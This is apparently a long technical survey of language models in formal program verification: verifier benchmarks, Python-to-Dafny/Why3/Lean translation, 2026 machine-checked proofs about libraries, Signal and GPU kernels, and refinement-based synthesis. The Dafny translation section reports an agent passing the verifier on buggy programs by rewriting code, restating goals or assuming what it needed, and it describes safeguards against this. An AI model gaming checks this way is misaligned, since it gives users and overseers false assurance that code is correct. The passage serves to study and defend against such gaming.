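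The 31.4% is a poor guide to what is possible now, because the models date from 2024 and 2025 and each had one attempt at each version of a function. They could not read VeriFast's error messages and try again. Donaldson, who had never used Lean before, says the models of late 2025 brought a sudden, large improvement in formal proof. The Galois post, written earlier that year, describes directing Claude Code through a Lean formalisation of a research paper and concludes that the work probably took longer than it would have by hand. The worst mistakes were rare misunderstandings that produced no error message. They were hard to find and fix because the agent typically wrote them into its comments and then relied on those comments in later attempts.

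### Translating the program before proving it

All of this assumes that a verifier exists for the program's language. Much AI-generated code is in Python, and existing Python verifiers cover little of what people write. Lahiri tried one, Nagini, on 206 short Python programs. It rejected 83% because they lacked type annotations. After a model added the annotations, 98% reached the verifier, but it proved only 2%. Lahiri attributes this mostly to missing formal descriptions of the libraries and conditions that the programs rely on.

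The alternative is to translate the program into a language that has a good verifier. *TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to add types to AI-generated Python and then rewrite it, with contracts, in WhyML, the language of Why3. An automated prover checked the result. If the check failed, the model received the error messages and its earlier attempts, and could try up to ten times.

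Nine of the ten test functions eventually passed. Functions with only if-else choices took 1.5 attempts on average, those with for-loops took 4, and those with while-loops took 5.5. Bubble sort failed all ten attempts. About half of the errors were mistakes about Why3 and its libraries, including references to libraries that don't exist, and about 30% were syntax errors. These percentages are rough because they come from only ten functions, but the overall picture resembles the VeriFast results.

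The successes are harder to interpret because each proof covers the WhyML program and its contract, and applies to the original Python program only if the translation is faithful. In the function that sums an array, the model struggled with the loop until its tenth attempt, when it replaced the loop with a recursive function that Why3 could prove. The recursive version probably computes the same sum, but no part of the system checks this. In binary search, the model replaced Python's floating-point numbers with real numbers, failed again, and got its proof after switching to integers. The model also wrote the contracts, and Danial and Khan observed that it fell back on simpler specifications when complex ones were too hard.

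The C version of the square root shows how an unfaithful translation can hide a bug. Dafny's ordinary integers have no upper limit, so a line-by-line translation would verify easily even though the C code could still overflow. A Python version would not have this problem, because Python's integers have no upper limit either.

Lahiri tested how often a model mistranslates programs into Dafny when doing so helps it pass the verifier. He took 103 correct programs and 103 with known bugs, each with a postcondition, and asked an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to produce a Dafny program that carried the specification and passed the verifier. He put no restrictions on how. The agent produced passing versions of 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. In 57% of the passing versions of buggy programs, it had rewritten the code. In 35% it had restated the goal using its own helper functions,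 and in the remaining 8% it had openly assumed something it needed. Dafny worked correctly every time, but the programs it checked in these cases were not faithful translations of the buggy originals.

Lahiri's remedy is to hide the goal from the model during translation. The model first describes the library functions and the precondition, and the system freezes both before showing the postcondition. For each translated line, the model must either quote the Python line it came from or label the translated line as having no counterpart. While translating, the model sees syntax and type errors but no failed proofs, so it gets no feedback that would help it repair the program's logic. During the proof, it may add lemmas and invariants but may not change anything frozen.

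Under these rules the system proved 72 of the 103 correct programs and only 5 of the buggy ones. One of those 5 was actually correct on every input its description allowed. In three others, the translation had narrowed the inputs, for example by turning a list of numbers into a list of integers when the bug appeared only with fractions. The last program was supposed to return the largest element of a list but returned that element plus one. When the model wrote its formal description of Python's `max`, it copied the program's faulty loop, so the specification had the same bug and the code matched it. The safeguards also needed a strong model. With GPT-5 mini, the system proved 56 correct programs and 38 buggy ones.

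*PastaLean* (Gupta, Markopoulos and Gadgil, 2026) converts Python to Lean by fixed rules instead of using a model. The same input therefore always gives the same output, and nobody can adjust the translation to suit a particular proof. A person or a model may still write the contract and the proof. For each Python program, PastaLean produces one version for proving and another for running. At least 97% of the test cases passed in each of three sets of programming exercises.

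Fixed rules can also be wrong, but their errors are systematic, so users can learn once when to expect them. In Python, if `a` is a list, then after `b = a` both names refer to that list, and adding an element through `b` also changes `a`. PastaLean's default translation treats the two as separate copies, which makes proofs easier but is wrong for programs that rely on the sharing. Users can turn on a more faithful treatment of memory, but this makes proofs harder. The version for proving also replaces floating-point numbers with exact real numbers, so it cannot reveal rounding errors.

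Many verifiers also translate the source program into an intermediate language before they compute any conditions, and a mistake in that translation could make a false proof look genuine. *ForTress* (2026), a paper on translating Fortran into Python, describes work on verifiers that produce a separate, checkable proof that the translation into the intermediate language was correct. Translation validation, which Necula introduced in 2000 for compilers, similarly compares the program before and after each transformation. Both methods need a precise account of what the source program means, but for the Python function `sum`, Lahiri had only a few sentences of English documentation to start from.

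## AI agents that prove properties of existing software

The programs in those experiments were mostly short exercises, but in October and November 2026, three groups reported proofs about software that people already use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the verification company Theorem to prove that 123 open-source libraries do not crash when other programs call them in certain ways. Google DeepMind proved security properties of the library behind the messaging app Signal. Researchers at Columbia University and the security company CertiK examined 149 programs that run AI models on graphics processors and proved 83 of them correct. All three groups worked on compiled code instead of the source code that programmers write.

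### From a fuzz test to a theorem

Most existing libraries have no formal specification, so someone has to supply one before a proof can start. A good specification is hard to write. Metz notes in the New York Times article *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

Anthropic and Theorem took their specifications from existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test runs a program on many machine-generated inputs and looks for crashes. The programmer writes an entry point for the test, a short function that receives a string of bytes and passes it to the library. All 123 libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which runs such tests for open-source software. The proofs cover 239 of their entry points.

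For the square root program, an entry point might read N from the first four bytes, compute r and stop. Let P be the compiled program, made up of the entry point and the library. One run of the fuzz test establishes, for a single string of bytes b, that

P, started on b, exits normally.

The theorem makes the same claim about all strings up to a certain size:

for every b shorter than 64 MB, P, started on b, exits normally.

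According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), P exits normally only if it finishes without a crash, a failed assertion or a memory-safety error such as reading past the end of an array. Whoever wrote the fuzz test had already decided which function to call and what counts as a failure, so nobody had to write a specification from scratch. Running the fuzzer for longer would never prove the theorem, because it can't try every string shorter than 64 MB; the number of such strings has more than 150 million digits.

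A proof can cover them all, just as the invariant for the square root covered any number of passes. Suppose a loop reads an input of n bytes one at a time, starting at position i = 0, and reads position i only if i < n. The invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ n is true at the start and after every pass, so no read falls outside the input, whatever n is. In compiled code, i is a number in a register and the input is a range of memory addresses, so the invariant is longer, but the argument is the same.

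Claude turned the fuzz tests into specifications and wrote the proofs, which Rocq checked, according to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина. A typical proof ran to about 600,000 lines. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports a total of 180 million lines. That is about 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, but the seL4 proof establishes far more about its program. Much of the difference in length probably comes from working with machine instructions, each of which makes only a small change to registers or memory.

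The project took a few weeks. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) contrasts this with the years of expert effort that verification used to take. Rocq checks the proofs, so nobody had to read them, but somebody still has to confirm that each specification matches the fuzz test it came from.

If the fuzz test could reach a bug in a library, the theorem was false and Claude could not prove it. РБК-Украина reports that the project uncovered hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed. One was a counter that could fall below zero and make a decompression routine write outside its memory. Another was a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. A bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, which helps explain why fuzzers had not found it. A proof limited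 to inputs under 10 MB would not have revealed it, and the actual proofs would not reveal a bug that needs 100 MB.

Claude also patched bugs and proved the theorem for the patched versions. The guarantee then applies to the patched code, so the library's users don't benefit until its maintainers accept the patch.

The proofs assume that each program runs on a single thread, is statically linked (all the code it needs is in one file), and has a fixed amount of memory. They also assume a simplified model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. They don't cover a server that handles requests on several threads, or a library function that no fuzz test calls. Most computers and phones have x86 or Arm processors, so the copy of a library that people use is usually a different binary from the one Claude verified.

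### A program that never crashes can still be wrong

A proof that a program doesn't crash is much weaker than a proof that it does what it should. *Provably Safe and Fast GPU Kernels in Rust* (Pasham, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who writes `a[i] - b[i]` but means `a[i] + b[i]`. The Rust compiler can guarantee that the program stays within its memory, but the answer will still be wrong.

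A square root program that always returns 0 never crashes either, so it would satisfy the theorem above. Asserting N < (r+1)² after the calculation would strengthen the theorem and expose the faulty program on any N of 1 or more. Asserting only r² ≤ N wouldn't expose it, because 0 ≤ N. The theorem guarantees only that the program doesn't crash and that the fuzz test's assertions hold, and many fuzz tests have no assertions because a fuzzer can detect crashes without them.

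The weaker property is still worth proving for a library that reads untrusted files. If the library writes outside its memory, an attacker may be able to take control of the program that uses it. "Doesn't crash" also needs little adaptation from one library to the next, which made it possible to cover 123 libraries in a few weeks. Proving that image decoders produce the right picture would require a formal description of each image format.

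### Signal's encryption library

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code project dealt with one library and proved much more about it. The target was libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's encryption protocol, compiled for Linux on 64-bit Arm processors (AArch64). The proofs cover two parts of the protocol, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. PQXDH lets two people agree on a secret key even if one is offline, provided that person has already left some information on a server. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys during the conversation, so somebody who steals one key can read only part of it.

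The properties concern confidentiality, authentication and recovery after a key leaks. Fuzz tests don't check these properties, because a program can send every message unencrypted without crashing. People therefore worked with several AI models to turn Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every specification, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Agents based on DeepMind's Gemini models then wrote the proofs in Lean.

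The proof first shows that a mathematical description of the protocol has the security properties, then that the binary behaves as the description requires. Both stages are necessary because code can depart from a secure protocol or correctly implement an insecure one. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports just over 1.2 million lines of Lean for the reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million for the reasoning about the binary. About 80% of the lines therefore connect the mathematics to the machine instructions.

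People did not read most of the codebase. The agents audited it and marked about 1% for human review. Lean checked the rest, but its check depends on about 26,000 lines that describe the machine and state the security properties.

DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in the verified parts. To test whether the method could detect any, the researchers put two old bugs back into an isolated copy of the code. ETV Bharat reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. Such a proof is better evidence than a failure to prove the code secure, which could mean only that the agents had given up. It also shows that the specifications exclude at least some insecure programs. But the test covered only two bugs, both of which the researchers already knew about.

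The whole project took four weeks. Earlier formal verification work by the Signal Foundation made the analysis faster, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. DeepMind has not disclosed what the project cost.

The result also covers less than some headlines suggest. A proof about one build of libsignal doesn't carry over to other software that implements the same protocol, so it doesn't support ETV Bharat's extension of the result to WhatsApp. It also doesn't cover the rest of the Signal app, which handles messages before encryption and after decryption. Within libsignal, the proofs assume that the low-level cryptographic functions meet their contracts. PQXDH itself protects message secrecy against future quantum computers, but its authentication still relies on an older assumption that a quantum computer might break.

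### GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a small program that thousands of threads run at once on a graphics processor. It is unrelated to an operating system kernel or the kernel of a proof assistant. Such programs account for most of a language model's computing time. A bug in a GPU kernel can make its results wrong without causing a crash, so a proof that the kernel never crashes would not rule out many of the errors that matter.

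TensorLean, the system from Columbia and CertiK, requires a kernel to terminate, produce the right output within a stated tolerance, leave all other memory unchanged and have no data races (Sutter, 2026, *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean*). A data race occurs when one thread writes to a memory location while another reads or writes it, with nothing to determine which goes first.

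TensorLean looks for races by working out which memory operations must happen before others. If every pair of conflicting operations has a fixed order, the final contents of memory are the same however the processor schedules the threads. TensorLean can then analyse the kernel as though it ran one step at a time, which keeps the proof manageable despite the enormous number of possible schedules. In FlashAttention-4, a kernel library that many language models depend on, TensorLean found a race that had not appeared in 17,760 test runs.

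The tolerance is necessary because fast kernels often reorder calculations, and computers round fractional numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. TensorLean first proves that the kernel's formula and the specification would agree exactly if there were no rounding. It then calculates a limit on the rounding error and checks that the total error stays within the tolerance. PastaLean uses exact real numbers, so it omits this last step.

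Developers write the specifications by hand in Lean. Each one has separate parts for the precondition, the mathematical formula, the tolerance, the layout of the data in memory and the memory the kernel may change. The specifications come to 10,278 lines for 151,285 lines of kernel source, or about one line for every 15. TensorLean generates much of the proof itself by symbolic execution, which follows the program with formulas in place of actual numbers. It then completes the proof with Lean's kernel and two SMT solvers, Z3 and cvc5. TensorLean is closer to the automatic tools of the previous section than to Claude or the DeepMind agents.

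In *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness*, Koska, Koska and Koska (2026) describe a similar system in which a language model can write the proofs. They used it to verify simple versions of FlashAttention, a matrix-multiplication kernel and a pipeline of three kernels, whereas TensorLean dealt with code that companies already run.

The 66 kernels that TensorLean could not prove correct led the researchers to 38 bugs. FlashAttention, which accounted for 102 of the 149 kernels, had 23 of the bugs, and 46 of its kernels failed at least one proof because of a bug in the source. Of the 38 bugs, 19 involved memory access and 13 involved numerical errors, with some bugs in more than one category. One would hope for a high failure rate from a strict specification applied to complicated code, but the rate also suggests that ordinary testing had missed many errors in some of the most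 heavily used AI software. HeadTopics' *CertiK and Columbia University Reveal 25 Bugs in AI Kernels* quotes none of the affected projects. It does quote Ronghui Gu, a co-founder of CertiK and professor at Columbia, who said that after fixing a bug, a team still has to prove that the repaired program meets its requirements.

### What a proof about the binary removes

Other groups prove properties of the source code instead. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company translates its cryptographic library SymCrypt from Rust into Lean and proves that the translated code meets published standards. Signal Shot, a programme funded by the Beneficial AI Foundation, is using the same kind of translation for Signal. Runtime Verification says in *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* that it plans to take part.

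A proof of this kind applies to the running program only if the translation into Lean is faithful and the compiler makes no mistakes. The Ethereum Foundation lists both among the assumptions behind one of its verification projects. Verifying the binary directly removes the translation and the compiler from the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to hold. TensorLean works on PTX, a low-level language between source code and binary, which Nvidia's software still has to translate into processor instructions.

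| What must be right | Proof about source code | Proof about PTX | Proof about a binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation of the source into the proof system | Yes | No | No |
| Compiler from source to low-level code | Yes | No | No |
| Final translation into machine instructions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Formal model of the low-level code | No | Yes | Yes |
| Specification, proof checker and hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes |

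Two of TensorLean's 38 bugs were miscompilations. The compiler turned correct source code into an incorrect kernel, so no proof about the source would have found them.

In the C version of the square root, the loop test overflows at r = 46,340. C leaves the result undefined, but the compiled binary has a definite behavior. With a typical compiler, 46,341² wraps round to −2,147,479,015, which is less than N, so the loop continues past the right answer. For N = 2,147,483,647 it never stops, because no signed 32-bit integer is larger than N. A proof that the program always exits normally would therefore fail, revealing the bug. A different compiler might produce code that behaves differently, so a proof about one binary doesn't apply to another, even if both came from the same source. Each new release therefore needs a new or repaired proof.

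A proof that doesn't rely on the compiler relies instead on a correct formal model of the processor. RISC-V has an official model, which the Ethereum Foundation's project uses. In AlphaProof Code, the agents themselves wrote the first Lean definitions of the Arm instructions, memory and system calls, according to Tom's Hardware. If an agent defined an instruction incorrectly, Lean would still accept proofs based on that definition, even though they might not hold for a real processor. Human review of those 26,000 lines is therefore more important than any review of the other 6.5 million.

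### Independent checks

Nearly all the figures above come from the developers, and the news reports mostly repeat them. Ehren Kret, Signal's chief technology officer, said that DeepMind's work gives the company "even greater confidence" in its code, but this endorsement is not a separate check.

Outsiders can rerun the proof checkers instead of trusting anyone's account of the proofs. UA.News reports that DeepMind is publishing its specification and proof for Signal. Anthropic has invited independent verification and is publishing some of its material, which EconoTimes says includes the proofs for programs that needed no changes, the specifications that Claude could not prove and some of the trusted components. EconoTimes doesn't mention the proofs for patched programs, perhaps because they would point attackers to bugs that the maintainers haven't fixed yet.

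The size of the proofs is not a serious obstacle. In November 2026 an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the Lean FRO ran it through Lean's checker and declared "full confidence" in it the next day. DeepMind's proof is less than half as long. Anthropic's total is ten times longer, but it consists of many separate proofs, so an outsider could check a few libraries at random.

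Checking what the theorems mean is harder. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state, and mathematicians agree on how to state it. For Signal, someone has to read 26,000 lines and know enough about cryptography and Arm processors to notice a mistake.

The bug counts are easier to test, because the maintainers of the affected software can confirm or reject each report. The TensorLean team sent all 38 of its bugs to the projects. Anthropic's experience with Project Glasswing, in which its models search for vulnerabilities without proving anything, is a reason to wait for the replies before relying on the count. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined the 7,349 findings Anthropic had listed publicly. He found that 1,654 were duplicates, Anthropic had withdrawn 419, and maintainers had fixed only 217, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds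 Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Bugs found through a failed proof should be more likely to be confirmed if each report includes an input that crashes the program, because anyone can run the program on that input.

Outsiders can also look for bugs in software that already has a proof. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* described five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that sells formally verified code. Symbolic Software says Cryspen closed its proposed fixes and accused it of bad faith. Cryspen responded with an article on the strengths and limits of formal verification.

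## Deriving a program from a formal specification

Claude, the DeepMind agents and TensorLean all worked on existing software. Correctness by construction starts from a specification and develops the program through a series of refinements. Each refinement replaces a specification or an incomplete program with something more concrete that satisfies everything the original required.

Dijkstra's guarded commands of 1975 gave such derivations a small language of their own, in which each branch of a choice or loop carries the condition under which it may run. Ralph-Johan Back and Carroll Morgan then developed refinement into a calculus that lets specifications and code stand side by side in one program. In Morgan's notation, the integer square root starts out as

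r : [N ≥ 0, r² ≤ N < (r+1)²]

The brackets contain the precondition and the postcondition, and the program may change only the variables before the colon. N isn't one of them, which rules out the trick of setting both N and r to 0.

Formally, T refines S if the weakest precondition wp(S, Q) implies wp(T, Q) for every postcondition Q. This means that from any starting state, T guarantees every postcondition that S guarantees. If T refines S and U refines T, then U refines S, so a series of small refinements is itself a refinement. Refining one part of a program also refines the whole, so the programmer can work on one unfinished part without looking at the others. Refinement can also be proved for finished programs. For example, the seL4 team proved that the kernel's C code refines an abstract description of the kernel.

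### The rules and their side conditions

Runge and colleagues list eight rules from a 2012 textbook by Derrick Kourie and Bruce Watson. Each rule either fills the hole S in a triple {P} S {Q} or changes the triple, and a person or a solver must check the rule's side condition.

| Rule | Result | Side condition |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | An instruction that does nothing | P implies Q |
| Assignment | x := E | P implies Q with E in place of x |
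| Sequence | S₁; S₂ | For some condition M, {P} S₁ {M} and {M} S₂ {Q} hold |
| Choice | if G₁ then S₁, …, if Gₙ then Sₙ | P implies that at least one G is true, and {P and Gᵢ} Sᵢ {Q} holds for each branch |
| Loop | while G do S₁, with invariant I and variant V | P implies I; I and not G imply Q; S₁ preserves I when G is true, and lowers V without taking it below 0 |
| Weaker precondition | {P′} S {Q} | P implies P′ |
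| Stronger postcondition | {P} S {Q′} | Q′ implies Q |

The eighth rule fills the hole with a call to an existing method whose contract fits. In the choice rule, several conditions may be true at once and any one of their branches may run, so each branch has to be correct on its own.

The rules for assignment and choice contain the same formulas that a verifier uses to compute weakest preconditions from existing code. When deriving a program, the programmer instead starts from a condition and looks for code that satisfies it.

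Correct use of the rules never produces a wrong program, but it may produce no program. For instance, a programmer could strengthen the postcondition of the square root to "r ≥ 0 and r² = N", because this implies r² ≤ N < (r+1)². No integer r satisfies the new postcondition for N = 10, so the programmer can't complete the derivation and has to return to the original postcondition.

### Linear search and binary search from one specification

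The postcondition of the square root has two halves, r² ≤ N and N < (r+1)². Setting r to 0 makes r² ≤ N true immediately. This suggests keeping r² ≤ N true throughout and running a loop until N < (r+1)² is true as well. The derivation takes four steps:

1. The sequence rule, with "r ≥ 0 and r² ≤ N" as the intermediate condition M, splits the problem into two holes. One has to establish M and the other has to get from M to the postcondition.
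2. The assignment r := 0 establishes M.
3. A loop fills the other hole. Its invariant is M and its test is the negation of N < (r+1)², which is (r+1)² ≤ N. When the loop stops, the invariant and the failed test together give the postcondition. The variant is N − r².
4. The loop body has to preserve M and lower N − r², so r has to grow. The assignment r := r+1 preserves M if (r+1)² ≤ N, and the loop test guarantees this.

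The result is the same linear search as before, and the side conditions are the verification conditions from its post-hoc proof. But this time the invariant was half of the postcondition and led to the loop test and most of the body, so nobody had to find one to fit an existing loop. Not every postcondition splits this way, and for harder problems a programmer may have to invent the invariant.

Linear search needs 1,000 passes for N = 1,000,000. To get a faster program, we can replace r+1 in the postcondition by a new variable h:

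r² ≤ N < h² and h = r+1

This implies the original postcondition, so the rules allow it. The invariant can be "0 ≤ r < h and r² ≤ N < h²", and the loop test can be h ≠ r+1. At the start, r = 0 and h = N+1 satisfy the invariant because N < (N+1)² for every N ≥ 0. Starting with h = N would not work, since N < N² is false for N = 0 and N = 1.

If h ≠ r+1, there is at least one integer m strictly between r and h. If m² ≤ N, the program can set r to m, and otherwise it can set h to m. Either way the invariant stays true and h − r falls. Any m between r and h would do, and the midpoint gives binary search:

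r := 0; h := N+1; while h ≠ r+1 do (m := (r+h) div 2; if m² ≤ N then r := m else h := m)

Here "div" means division rounded down. For N = 10, the pair (r, h) goes from (0, 11) to (0, 5), (2, 5), (3, 5) and (3, 4) in four passes, one more than linear search takes. For N = 1,000,000, binary search needs at most 20 passes, while linear search needs 1,000. Both programs satisfy the specification, which doesn't cover running time, so the programmer has to choose between them for other reasons.

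In C with signed 32-bit integers, the two programs also start to overflow at different values of N. Linear search overflows only when r reaches 46,340, which requires N to be above 2.1 billion. Binary search already overflows at N = 92,681, where the first midpoint is 46,341 and its square is too large. The derivation does not rule out this overflow because its side conditions assume unbounded integers. For C, each assignment would also need a side condition that the result fits. One repair that preserves the invariant is to start h at 46,341 instead of N+1. N < h² is then true for every 32-bit N, and m² always fits because m stays below h.

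### Programs from proofs

In these derivations a person chose every step. In program synthesis, a machine chooses. Polgreen, in *Making The Most Out Of Large Language Models For Program Synthesis*, writes the problem as

∃P ∀x σ(P, x)

which asks for a program P such that the specification σ holds for every input x.

*A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*, a 1980 paper by Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger, treats this as a problem for a theorem prover. To get a square root program, the prover has to show that for every N ≥ 0 there is an r with r² ≤ N < (r+1)². If the proof shows how to find r, it contains a program. A case distinction in the proof becomes a choice in the program, and an induction becomes recursion. The simplest proof uses induction on N:

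- For N = 0, r = 0 works.
- Suppose r works for N. If (r+1)² ≤ N+1, then r+1 works for N+1. Otherwise r still works.

A proof by induction from N−1 to N gives a program that finds the integer square root of N by first finding the root of N−1. For N = 1,000,000 this takes 1,000,000 steps, far more than linear search. Another proof uses induction from N div 4 to N. If s is the root of N div 4, the root of N is either 2s or 2s+1, and one comparison determines which. The resulting program takes only 10 steps for N = 1,000,000. Both proofs establish the same theorem, but the choice of induction determines the algorithm.

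A proof by contradiction would not help here, because it could show that some r exists without showing how to find it. A constructive proof does show how, and proof assistants such as Rocq (formerly Coq) can extract a program from it. Extraction also turns CompCert, which Leroy programmed directly in Coq, into a running compiler.

Both routes have mostly produced small programs. An automatic prover has to find the right induction, which is as hard as finding a loop invariant, and the number of possible proof steps grows quickly with the length of the proof. With extraction from a proof assistant, people can guide the proof past those difficulties, but they have to do much of the laborious work that seL4 and CompCert required.

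### Search with counterexamples

Another approach is to guess a program and check it. In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), which Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues introduced in 2006, a synthesizer looks for a program that works on a short list of inputs. A verifier then looks for an input on which that program fails. If it finds one, the input goes on the list and the synthesizer tries again. If the verifier shows that no such input exists, the program is correct.

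Polgreen's example asks for a function f of two integers x and y that is at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. In other words, f has to return the larger number. Suppose the synthesizer tries short expressions first:

| Candidate | Counterexample (x, y) |
|---|---|
| x | (0, 1) |
| y | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 0) |
| x + y | (1, 1) |
| if x ≥ 1 then 1 else y | (2, 0) |
| if x ≥ y then x else y | None |

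The list of inputs rules out many candidates before the verifier runs on them. For example, the constant 0 fails on (0, 1). In syntax-guided synthesis, a common variant, the user also supplies a grammar that limits which expressions the synthesizer may try.

The method becomes impractical for longer programs because the number of candidates grows too quickly. With only the symbols 0, 1, x and y and addition, there are 172,032 expressions with five additions and about 70 billion with ten. Good synthesizers skip most duplicates, but this only delays the problem. Mukherjee and Delaware (2024), in *Towards Automated Verification of LLM-Synthesized C Programs*, add that checking each candidate takes a lot of computation. If the program has a loop, the verifier also needs an invariant, so the synthesizer has to search for both the program and the invariant.

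A language model's answers can guide which programs the search tries first, even when they are wrong. Polgreen and two colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for solutions and counted how often each grammar rule appeared in its wrong answers. A wrong answer such as "if x ≥ y then x else 0" is close to the right one, so a search that favours the same rules should find the right one sooner. Combining GPT-3.5 with their search solved more problems than either did alone. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, but the method would work with any model whose wrong answers are close to correct ones.

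### Language models inside a derivation

Researchers tried to automate refinement long before they could use language models. *A Framework for Automated and Certified Refinement Steps* (Griesmayer, Liu and colleagues, 2011) describes a tool that searches for a sequence of rules leading from one given program to another. Each rule comes with a lemma in Isabelle, so when the search succeeds, the tool can also generate the proof. *Programming Language Features for Refinement* (2016) describes Dafny's refinement features and calls them "far from perfect". In Griesmayer's system, somebody still had to write the more concrete program, which a language model can propose.

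In *LLM-based Program Synthesis in Correctness-by-Construction Engineering*, Kodetzki, Grimm and colleagues had models write only the assignments and method calls that complete a derivation, such as r := 0 and r := r+1 in the square root program. People had already chosen the refinement rules, invariants and intermediate conditions.

Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology took 57 specifications from 15 Java methods, including basic algorithms, list operations and a simplified bank account. Assignments alone could satisfy 48 of the specifications, and the other 9 required method calls. Four models tried each task ten times, with no feedback or memory of earlier attempts, and the Java verifier KeY checked the results. The researchers also ran an existing syntax-guided synthesizer, built on the solver cvc5, once on each task.

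| Method | Verified | Verified or judged correct by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 450 of 570 (78.9%) | 80.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 410 of 570 (71.9%) | 74.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 393 of 570 (68.9%) | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 384 of 570 (67.4%) | 72.6% |
| Synthesizer using cvc5 | 6 of 57 (10.5%) | 10.5% |

The synthesizer's score is weak evidence about symbolic search in general, because the synthesizer supports only basic assignments and arithmetic and could not attempt changes to arrays or method calls.

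The models' scores look low for tasks that often need a single line, but many of the 643 failures had little to do with reasoning about programs. In 261 cases the model returned nothing. GPT-5.5 accounted for 124 of these and Grok for 95. Another 133 answers referred to Java objects incorrectly, and 87 were correct calls to a recursive factorial method that KeY could not verify. The remaining 162 failures, about a quarter, were other kinds of wrong code.

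Retrying with the same prompt would have helped little, because Claude solved 37 of the 57 tasks in all ten runs and 8 in none, leaving only 12 with mixed results. Switching models would have helped more. On two versions of a method that adds an element to a list, Claude failed all 30 attempts and Gemini succeeded in all 30. Choosing the best model for each method in hindsight would raise the total to 499 of 570, or 88%. A user can't know the best model in advance, but could try several and use KeY to reject the wrong answers.

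These results provide little evidence about whether a model could carry out a whole derivation. In the square root example, r := r+1 is easy to find once somebody has chosen the invariant and the loop test. Kodetzki and colleagues leave choosing refinement rules automatically to future work. They also warn that the specifications might be wrong or too weak. Their diagram of a derivation for finding the largest element of an array contains such an error, because it requires the index j to stay below the array's length in every state, although the loop ends only when j equals the length. The version they tested was presumably different, because KeY accepted nearly all the answers for that method.

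### Letting the model choose the steps

In *Automated program refinement* (Cai, Hou and colleagues, 2025), the model chooses the refinement rules as well. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods for Trustworthy AI Agents* (2024) describes how such a system works. The tool gives the model a specification and the available rules, and the model picks a rule and writes the corresponding code. The tool then computes the side conditions and passes them to automatic provers. If a proof fails, the model receives the error, possibly with a counterexample, and tries again.

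*Towards Large Language Model Aided Program Refinement* (Cai, Hou and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, describes a mistake that side conditions can catch. GPT-4 and the programming assistant Copilot each wrote a program that finds the square root of a real number N by binary search between 0 and N. This fails when N is between 0 and 1, because the root is then larger than N (for N = 0.25, the root is 0.5). In a derivation like the one above, the mistake would show up in the first step, because the initial upper bound would not satisfy the invariant.

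When the researchers pointed this out, GPT-4 switched to a method that repeatedly replaces x with the average of x and N/x while x² > N. In exact arithmetic, x keeps getting closer to the root, but a computer rounds its numbers, so x can stop changing while x² is still slightly above N, and then the loop never ends. Cai and colleagues found that this happens for N = 5. The loop rule would have required a variant that decreases on every pass, and none exists if x stays the same.

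The 2025 system can also add new rules to its collection. Cai and colleagues report that it generated more robust code than earlier methods and needed less time for refinement and verification. According to the project's website, *Refine4LLM*, the experiments used a January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. A model that weak may have needed guidance at every step, so we can't tell from the experiments how much a current model would gain from that guidance. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) applies the approach to hardware designs.

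Mukherjee and Delaware left the steps to the model but restricted the form of the program. Their system, SynVer, requires C code that uses recursion instead of loops. A recursive function doesn't need a loop invariant because the proof can assume, at the recursive call, that the function's contract holds for the smaller problem. The user has already written that contract. SynVer also rejects helper functions because they would need contracts of their own.

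Their example joins two linked lists. The version with a loop needs an elaborate invariant, much like the VeriFast function that appends a node. The recursive version has a shorter proof that is easier to automate, but it needs additional memory for every element of the first list, so a very long list could crash the program. Choosing a program because it is easier to prove correct can therefore introduce problems that the specification doesn't cover.

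### Checks while the model is writing

A checker can also intervene before a step is complete, as Graham-Lengrand's proposed type checker would do at every token. Kanda's thesis takes a coarser approach with RefineStat, which generates statistical models as programs. RefineStat ensures that every probability distribution in the program is valid and has well-formed parameters. If the result then fails a reliability check, RefineStat regenerates one component of the statistical model, such as the assumptions about an unknown quantity before seeing any data. With this help, small language models often matched or beat larger ones such as OpenAI's o3. The reliability checks are statistical, so passing them doesn't prove the program correct.

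Refinement suits this kind of checking because every hole has its own specification. In the derivation of binary search, a solver could reject h := N as soon as the model wrote it, because N < h² would be false for N = 0. A checker that had only the postcondition of the whole program couldn't reject the line yet, since later code might change h.

### Symbolic tools and language models compared

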